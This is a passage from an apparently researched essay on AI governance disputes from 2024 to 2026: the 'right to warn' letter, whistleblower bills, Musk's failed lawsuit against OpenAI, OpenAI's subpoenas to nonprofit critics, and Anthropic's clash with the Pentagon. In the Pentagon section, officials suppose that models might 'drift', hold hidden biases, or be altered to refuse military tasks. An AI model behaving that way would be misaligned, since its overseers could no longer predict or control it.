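### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, and two were from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Hinton and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

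The signatories argued that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers of AI are not yet illegal. They asked companies to support a culture of open criticism, stop punishing criticism about risk, and create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. Their most contentious demand was that employees should be able to publish confidential information about risks if other channels failed. They accepted that staff should use any adequate internal process first, but a company could still fear that one mistaken employee would expose its secrets.

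Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that readers hoping for dramatic revelations would be disappointed. In the accompanying press coverage, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this but soon admitted that it had run the test in India without the joint safety board's approval, so his complaint was correct, though narrow.

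### Lawmakers' questions to OpenAI

Lawmakers asked OpenAI about issues the departures had raised. In a letter that Senator Schatz's office (2024) published on 22 July, five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the 20 percent promise, stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements and give up its power to exclude critics from share sales. Kwon's reply of 31 July also described an anonymous "Integrity Line" that OpenAI had introduced in March for reporting concerns.

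By then anonymous whistleblowers had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally stopped staff from talking to regulators (Associated Press, 2024). The leaked release allowed employees to give information to government agencies but made them waive money from some official claims. The complaint alleged that OpenAI's contracts took away the rewards that Congress uses to encourage whistleblowers. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who had campaigned against restrictive secrecy agreements for over a decade, asked OpenAI for the new contracts. He also cited a *Washington Post* report that staff had "squeezed" the safety tests of the GPT-4o model to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners.

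A week later Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democratic members of Congress, asked OpenAI to list every product that had bypassed its safety procedures. They combined the well-supported complaints of 2024 with a weaker story from 2023, that the board had removed Altman partly because of "concerns over commercializing advances before understanding the consequences". For this they cited a Reuters article about Q*, a supposed breakthrough. WilmerHale's lawyers had rejected that kind of explanation for the removal five months earlier.

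### Whistleblower laws

In May 2025 Senator Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that it would protect employees and contractors who report AI security weaknesses or violations in good faith, even if they cannot prove that anyone broke a law. This answers one of the main complaints in the "right to warn" letter. When 22 groups backed the bill, Grassley's office justified it by citing AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and secrecy agreements. The departures' influence on this bill is therefore much easier to document than the influence of Altman's removal on the EU's AI Act, though Grassley would probably have been receptive anyway.

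The bill went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* listed no further action as of June 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

California acted sooner. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broad AI safety bill with whistleblower protections, in September 2024, but a year later he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers who can deal with it, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections apply only to staff whose job involves assessing or managing serious safety risks, and they don't cover warnings to the press.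 If the law had been in force when Leike left, he could have used it to report a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general, but it would not have protected his posts on X.

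## Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the subpoenas to nonprofit critics

Elon Musk accused OpenAI in court of abandoning the same safety-minded mission that Leike and his colleagues thought it was neglecting. His lawyers called several of the company's former directors and employees as witnesses. But Musk owned a competitor, xAI, which he had launched in 2023. OpenAI argued that this was his real reason for suing, and later suspected nonprofits with similar complaints of working with him.

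### Musk's claim and OpenAI's reply

Musk sued in California state court in February 2024 and in federal court that August. His main claim was breach of charitable trust. He argued that Altman and Brockman had accepted his $38 million in donations for a particular charitable purpose and were legally bound to use the money for it. His lawyers relied on messages from 2015, quoted in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). In them, Musk told Altman that governance was "critical" because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman described a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely.

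According to Musk, OpenAI then moved its staff and intellectual property into a business backed by Microsoft. His lawyer Steven Molo compared this to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported.

When Musk testified in April 2026, he presented his case as a matter of safety. He said that OpenAI existed because Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist", someone who cares more about humans than about an AI that might have feelings. He also said he had warned President Obama about AI in 2015. He argued that the people building artificial general intelligence should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's founding announcement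 had used almost the same words.

Musk asked the court to remove Altman and to make the defendants give up as much as $134 billion. Shortly before the trial, he asked for any money to go to OpenAI's charity instead of to him. This made it harder to argue that he was suing for the money, but a win would still have badly damaged one of xAI's competitors.

OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk had known about its plans. In counterclaims filed in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) accused him of trying to "take down OpenAI" and build a competitor "not for humanity but for Elon Musk". A year later, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reported.

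Two days before the trial, Musk contacted OpenAI's founders about a settlement. When Brockman rebuffed him, Musk replied that by the end of the week "you and Sam will be the most hated men in America", according to The Ringer (2026). The reply shows how personal the quarrel had become, though the settlement approach itself proves little because many people try to settle just before trial.

### Why Musk left in 2018

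When Musk resigned from OpenAI's board in February 2018, he publicly cited a possible conflict of interest, because Tesla was doing more and more work on AI. At trial he told the jury that he had left because his co-founders decided to start a for-profit company and would not give him a fair share of it. Altman and Brockman testified that he had demanded control, stopped the funding when they refused, and tried to merge OpenAI into Tesla before giving up on it. Neither side told the jury that he had left because OpenAI was careless about safety.

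The emails from the time mostly support Altman and Brockman. In 2015 Musk thought a nonprofit was not the "optimal" structure, and by mid-2017 he wrote that it "may not be the right one now". That August an OpenAI program beat one of the world's best players of the video game Dota, and the founders concluded from the project that progress would require billions of dollars of computing power a year. All of them then wanted a for-profit company. According to OpenAI's counterclaims, Musk wanted to be its chief executive, own most of the shares and appoint most of the board. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", and in September his wealth manager registered a new corporation for the purpose.

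Sutskever objected in an email that this could make Musk the dictator of artificial general intelligence. He wrote that Musk claimed not to want such control but had shown during the talks that "absolute control" was "extremely important" to him. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. He later proposed that Tesla absorb OpenAI and serve as its "cash cow", because he believed OpenAI would otherwise certainly fail against Google. The others refused, and he left to work on AI at Tesla. His stated reason for leaving, a conflict of interest, was therefore real, but it followed a struggle over who would run OpenAI.

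OpenAI's lawyers chose these passages and had good reason to leave out anything that made Musk look better. His phrase "initial control", for example, suggests that he expected his majority to shrink. Still, the words are his own, and Sutskever was not a loyal ally of Altman, whom he later accused of lying. The judge also saw signs that Musk had considered making OpenAI a for-profit company himself, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

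At the trial, Brockman recalled a meeting at which Musk at first seemed open to Altman becoming chief executive, but ended by saying that "people needed to know he was in charge", AP reported. Altman testified that Musk had also wanted his control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Brockman and Altman were both defendants, so the emails are better evidence than their memories.

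Other documents suggest that Musk had reason to feel deceived. Brockman wrote in his journal during OpenAI's early years that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out of it. Another note in the evidence reads "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", where "b-corp" means a public benefit corporation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quoted that note in January 2026 and reported the view of Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, that OpenAI's leaders had knowingly given Musk false assurances.

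The fight over control was arguably itself about safety. Altman testified that he and his co-founders had started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. Sutskever made the same argument in his email, and a single owner of the most powerful technology in the world would be a danger even if the technology worked perfectly. But this is a safety argument against Musk, and it does not support the idea that he left because he was more cautious than the others.

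Musk left OpenAI mainly because of a corporate dispute. In 2017 all four founders feared what AI might do and wanted to raise billions to build it, so they would probably have fallen out over control even if they had agreed completely about AI risk. The motive for the lawsuit is less certain, since Musk had been warning people about AI for years before he had a competing company to protect. *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* noted that Musk signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause while he was launching xAI. He may have sincerely feared an AI race and still wanted to win it. But he sued over the for-profit structure only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had founded a for-profit rival, which makes rivalry the better explanation. His motive does not settle whether OpenAI broke its promises to him.

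### What the jury could hear about AI risk

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had to decide how relevant the dangers of AI were to a case about a charity. Musk wanted Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had endorsed the "right to warn" letter, to testify before the jury. At a hearing in March, OpenAI's lawyer asked her to at least stop Russell from calling AI an existential threat to humanity. The lawyer said that Russell had put the risk at 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years without any scientific basis, and that jurors might start worrying about themselves and their families, according to Local News Matters.

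Russell had offered the court four opinions:

1. AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
2. Without more investment in understanding and controlling it, it carries substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider harm to society.
3. Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite the risks.
4. If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic.

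The judge allowed the first three opinions and excluded the fourth. She explained why in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). She found Russell well qualified and thought AI's risks directly related to Musk's theory of the case, even though Russell had not studied OpenAI's own safety practices. But Russell's fourth opinion cited other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction, which Musk's lawyers confirmed he did not adopt as his own, and an expert witness may not simply pass on other people's out-of-court statements. The judge also decided that the danger of such numbers unfairly prejudicing the jury far outweighed their value as evidence.

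Molo tried again on 30 April, before the jurors came in. He told the judge that "we all could die because of AI" and that it was ironic to keep this from the jury, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). AP quoted her as replying that it was also ironic that his client, "despite these risks, is creating a company that is in the exact same space". She suspected that plenty of people "don't want to put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands", but said that this did not matter either. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, adding that a federal court might hold one someday.

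In the same exchange, the judge said that there were risks, "sure", and she did not rule that the fear of extinction was unreasonable. She objected that the risks would distract the jury from the charity. She also stopped both sides from arguing at length about which of them cared more about safety. Some jurors submitted questions about AI safety, but she did not let the lawyers respond to them.

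Russell testified on Monday 4 May, at a rate of $5,000 an hour. He told the jury about racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, cyberattacks, and chatbot users whose emotional attachments had led them into psychosis. He also mentioned misalignment. He said the first company to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) "would have a very big advantage" and would keep extending its lead. He described a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety".

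OpenAI's lawyers objected to some of Russell's testimony as speculation, and the judge agreed about his predictions on jobs. She also struck out a remark about Anthropic's model Mythos. Musk's lawyers had 30 minutes to question Russell. *Individual vs systemic risk*, live coverage of the hearing, reported that after 20 minutes hardly anything he had said concerned OpenAI in particular. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) similarly criticized Russell for making the race sound dangerous without showing that OpenAI had broken a specific commitment. That is true, but nobody had asked him to study OpenAI's commitments.

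The judge also kept from the jury two pieces of evidence that bear on whether OpenAI's disputes were about safety. The first was a series of posts from 17 May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive gave his reasons for leaving. Her order did not name him, but the date and description fit Leike's complaint about "shiny products", the best-known safety complaint against the company. She ruled that the posts were hearsay, meaning statements made outside court, and rejected the argument that they helped to explain why Musk had sued so late. The second was the findings of the WilmerHale review of Altman's removal, which would have helped OpenAI and are its best-known answer to the view that the removal in 2023 was about safety.

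### The verdict

Without a full argument about safety, the trial became largely a dispute over who was lying. In his closing argument, Molo told the jurors that if they did not believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win". OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy called Musk a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Musk had already conceded that he had no contract with OpenAI about the terms of his donation, saying "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026).

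On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both of his claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman too late. The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind the judge, but she adopted the finding the same day and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

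Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so whether that claim was on time depended on whether he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before August 2021. He said he realised what had happened only in late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had ended in 2017, that it had announced its for-profit arm in 2019, and that it had offered him shares in that arm, which he declined. Gerrit De Vynck, who covered the trial for the *Washington Post*, said in a PBS interview published by Bennett and Holmes that Musk admitted reading only the first page of some documents OpenAI had sent him.

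The jurors did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had betrayed it. The judge had called the first question "a toss-up" when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before the trial. The jurors also did not rule on OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence, that Musk had tried to hire away its staff to build a rival. The verdict therefore did not settle the safety-minded case against OpenAI or much of the commercial case against Musk.

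After the verdict, Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk was right that the verdict was only about timing, but he went too far in treating his accusation of theft as proved. Savitt may well have been right about Musk's motives, but the jury made no finding about them.

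Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a decision. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the trial judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when Musk learned of the alleged breach is a question of fact. Appeals courts seldom reopen such questions. If the court hears the appeal, it will almost certainly consider only a narrow legal question, such as when a reasonable person would have understood that OpenAI had changed (University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*).

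Musk's companies have a second case against OpenAI, which a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, will hear in March 2027. They accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market, according to *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026) from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. Apple settled in September. The complaint is purely about competition, which makes it easier to see the first case as part of a commercial fight too.

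### The subpoenas to nonprofits

In the summer of 2025, while both sides were collecting evidence, OpenAI began sending subpoenas to organisations that had criticised it. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony, and a party to a lawsuit can serve one on people outside the case. At least seven nonprofits received them, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included the San Francisco Foundation, the AI safety group Encode, and the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies and had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history.

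Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder and only employee, learned of his subpoena on the evening of 19 August, when his roommate messaged him that a man with legal documents was knocking on their door (Field (2025), *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*). Encode's top lawyer, Nathan Calvin, had received two subpoenas earlier that month, one for the organisation and one for himself. In October, Calvin described the experience in a post on X that spread widely, and accused OpenAI of intimidation, according to Krietzberg (2025), *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*.

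In subpoenas that reporters saw, OpenAI demanded information about donors and all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Particle News. Johnston said that OpenAI also asked about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor his group had spoken to, and what the group had told the former employees. The Decoder reported that OpenAI sought communications with journalists as well.

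Kwon defended the subpoenas as a routine part of the case against Musk. He said OpenAI had accused Musk of running a campaign against it, so it was fair to ask who had funded its newly active critics and whether they had coordinated with Musk. He also said that Encode had taken Musk's side early on and that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, the California safety bill, and said it had only commented on how to fit the bill together with other standards.

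There was little public evidence that the groups were tied to Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting his case, which was a good reason to question it, but it denied any contact with him. The other six groups had played no part in the lawsuit. Encode, the Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation all denied taking his money. Musk and the critics both opposed OpenAI's restructuring, but they could have done so independently.

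OpenAI's suspicion looked absurd in the case of Jeffrey Gardner, who teaches people to pass the law school entrance exam. OpenAI had sent him requests and called him a "prop" used to "hide the true identity" of one of its opponents. His home belonged to a company called Tesla Place, LLC. According to Gizmodo, Gardner said the company was named after a street he used to live on and had no connection with Musk. Gizmodo allowed that a rich rival might still be funding some of OpenAI's critics. Denials from the people under suspicion can't rule that out, and OpenAI was entitled to look for payments.

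OpenAI could have tested its suspicion of Musk's involvement by requesting only records of money from Musk and messages exchanged with him or his staff. But it also asked for records of what a small nonprofit told reporters or members of Congress, which would mostly reveal how OpenAI's critics worked and who helped them. Without OpenAI's internal messages, it is impossible to determine whether the company meant to frighten the recipients, but they had good reason to feel that it was investigating their criticism as well as their funding.

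Some OpenAI employees thought so too. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that he was possibly risking his whole career, but "this doesn't seem great". He warned that OpenAI must not do things that would make it a frightening power instead of a virtuous one. Since he still worked there, he had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

### What the affair cost safety advocates and what it gave them

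Musk was the most famous person to argue that OpenAI had betrayed its mission. OpenAI had strong evidence that he wanted to control the company and owned a rival, and the judge agreed that his "credibility and potential financial incentives" were relevant to the case. The argument then sounded suspicious when other people made it. Researchers and small charities that objected to the restructuring had to show that Musk was not behind their objections, although OpenAI had offered little reason to think he was.

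Some safety advocates had taken that risk knowingly. Encode had filed its brief, and in April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to hear their view that the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots. This gave them a place in a case that OpenAI could not ignore, but it also made them easier to describe as Musk's supporters. OpenAI also subpoenaed the groups that had stayed out of the lawsuit.

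In return, the public got sworn evidence that no nonprofit could have obtained on its own. Murati, Toner and McCauley testified about why the board had lost trust in Altman, and Rosie Campbell testified about OpenAI's turn towards products. Brockman had to reveal that his stake in the company was worth about $30 billion. Musk's lawyers showed that Altman held more than $1.65 billion in companies such as the fusion developer Helion and the chip maker Cerebras, which had since signed multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. De Vynck thought the trial had brought "a lot of transparency" and strengthened doubts about Altman's honesty, but he did not expect investors to care much as long as the company kept growing.

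This evidence is most useful for arguing that outsiders should check what AI companies tell them. It is much less useful for arguing that OpenAI's models are dangerous, because the judge kept most of that subject out of the courtroom. It also came from lawyers working for a competitor, so anyone who cites it will probably be challenged on its source.

Everyone who follows OpenAI benefited, but the nonprofits bore most of the burden. Musk could pay for a three-week trial and the lawyers for an appeal, while the Midas Project had one employee to deal with OpenAI's demands. Some subpoena recipients said insurers had refused to cover them and legal work had slowed them down. The subpoenas were also among several things about OpenAI that worried leaders of other charities and foundations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

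## Anthropic's disputes with the US government in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's lawyers treated Musk's talk of safety as cover for a rival's interests. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", had already made a similar charge against Anthropic. Responding to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, he wrote on X on 14 October 2025 that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

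Whether Anthropic was fear-mongering depends on how dangerous AI is, which can't be settled by reading a bill. The charge of regulatory capture is easier to check because it implies that the rules Anthropic wanted would hurt small companies more than they hurt Anthropic.

### The rules Anthropic had backed

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. His best evidence against the accusation was SB 53, a California AI safety law that Anthropic had supported. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols but exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei wrote that Anthropic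 had proposed an early version of this exemption to protect startups, tens of thousands of which were its customers. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $7 billion a year, so it had to comply.

The startups Sacks wanted to protect are exempt from SB 53, so the law doesn't fit the usual pattern of regulatory capture. But Anthropic had voluntarily published the kind of safety policy the law requires since 2023, so it had to change little, and the law can still favour Anthropic over large rivals that have done less.

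Sacks had a stronger argument about the other states. Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. That left states free to pass laws with no exemption for startups. Amodei said he preferred a single federal standard and had opposed the ban because it didn't include one. He also pointed out that Anthropic gave up revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. This was a real sacrifice, but he also supported limits on chip exports to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

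On this evidence, the charge is wrong about SB 53 and unproven for the rest of Anthropic's lobbying. Most of the facts come from Amodei himself, though anyone can confirm the exemption by reading the law.

Some of Anthropic's defenders had no obvious motive to help it. Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI, took Anthropic's side, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) called the idea that AI safety was only a commercial tactic "a convenient line for the accelerationists".

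In his reply to Sacks, Amodei also listed what Anthropic and the administration had in common, including an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Four months later, the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a threat to national security.

### The contract terms

The fullest public account of that dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side contested.

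American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. These limits were only contractual promises, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance while the limits were in force.

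In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two of them.

Amodei explained his objections in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

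Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. His argument against a veto is serious, because voters can remove a government that misuses its weapons but not Anthropic's managers, and a commander can't rely on a tool whose maker might object during an operation. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to phone them in real time for permission to make an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

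Hegseth ended the meeting by threatening to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. That label is meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

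### The government's response and OpenAI's deal

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. To justify the sanction, he accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". Critics had used the same association against OpenAI's directors in 2023.

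Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. In a memo to staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater", and wrote that much of what they said about it was "just straight up lies". The Information published the memo on 4 March. Amodei had just lost a customer to a competitor and had distrusted Altman since their years together at OpenAI, so the memo is weak evidence about OpenAI's contract.

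The terms of OpenAI's contract matter for judging the Pentagon's motives. If the Pentagon accepted real limits from OpenAI, it did not object to limits in principle, so something else about Anthropic must have bothered it. If those limits restricted nothing, OpenAI won the work by conceding what Anthropic had refused to. Only the full contract could show which is true.

### Two courts, two answers

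Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the first designation on 26 March, according to Anthropic's brief in the second case (Anthropic, 2026). By then the government had retreated from Hegseth's announcement, and its lawyers had told her that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website.

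On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism and denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who complained that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He had also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but the company had no access to Claude once the military installed it.

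The Pentagon's own conduct was the strongest evidence against it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin thought that nobody who feared sabotage would have done either. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

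The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on the second designation, ruling 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing tasks the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic could do this without secret access to an installed model, by training new restrictions into the next one. But the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and Lin noted that the government had not explained why those tests would miss the problem.

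ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covered. Hegseth posted, "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk."

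On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic under one law, although a judge has found that it broke another law by doing much the same thing.

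### What "safety" meant in the Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon dispute covered several different issues, though journalists often described it as a fight over AI safety, and Lin used the phrase in one of her headings. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was about safety in an engineer's sense, since Amodei thought the model would make mistakes. The company objected to surveillance because of concerns about government power, a problem that a perfectly reliable Claude would have made worse.

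Anthropic's two objections had little to do with AI escaping human control. Michael came closest to raising that fear when he wrote that AI models were "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and might "drift" or contain hidden biases. He was using familiar AI safety arguments against a company that had helped to popularise them. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

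Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms before OpenAI announced its deal, so rivalry with OpenAI did not cause Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. But the Pentagon could be inflexible because it had other suppliers, as Hegseth told Amodei.

The remaining dispute is about who decides how the military may use a product it has bought, a reading supported by both the statements from the time and the emails that came out in court. Hegseth's own words suggest that agreement about the risks would not have prevented the dispute, because he found Anthropic's concerns understandable and still would not let a supplier write them into a contract. But without those concerns, Anthropic would have had no reason to refuse. The dispute was therefore mixed, since it required both Anthropic's concerns about the risks and the disagreement over who decides.

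Neither cause explains why the punishment was so severe. A buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, as Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. In his internal memo, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon was hostile because Anthropic had not supported Trump, favoured AI regulation, and had kept its two limits. The D.C. Circuit majority, however, accepted the Pentagon's stated fear as reasonable, so the reason for the punishment is still in dispute.

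Anthropic's refusal can also be read as a commercial move. Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for public relations, and the refusal did make its claims to principle more believable. But this was expensive publicity, since Anthropic risked the $200 million agreement, all its other federal work and, under Hegseth's announcement, its business with every military contractor. OpenAI gained a customer, and the Pentagon showed other suppliers how much business they could lose by refusing.

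### Who supported Anthropic

Many of Anthropic's supporters in court backed it for reasons other than AI risk. In April, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) considered Anthropic's request to suspend the second designation and did not grant it. The court listed briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Foundation for American Innovation, and a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Industry Trade Associations (2026) also filed a brief on Anthropic's side. The App Association (2026), which represents software developers, argued that the ban would place a heavy burden on small businesses that sell software to the government and its contractors. Its position conflicts with Sacks's claim that Anthropic was an enemy of small technology companies.

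Some OpenAI and Google employees also backed Anthropic, speaking for themselves rather than their employers. They feared that punishing a company for stating the limits of its own product would discourage people across the industry from discussing the risks of AI. Their support is harder to attribute to self-interest than Anthropic's own position, because their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. But they had a personal reason to worry, since the government could treat their own companies the same way.

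This coalition was much broader than the AI safety movement because its members did not have to agree about AI. A retired general could think Claude should guide weapons and still object to the government blacklisting an American company over a contract. The coalition's support therefore shows little about how many people accept Anthropic's warnings.

### Amodei's proposals and the second charge of capture

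By the second half of 2026, Anthropic was in a much stronger commercial position, and its calls for regulation met more suspicion. In August, Sacks, who was no longer AI czar but still advised the White House, said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Employees of several AI companies had asked the government for help with something similar in July. Altman and Musk both welcomed Amodei's essay. Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down.

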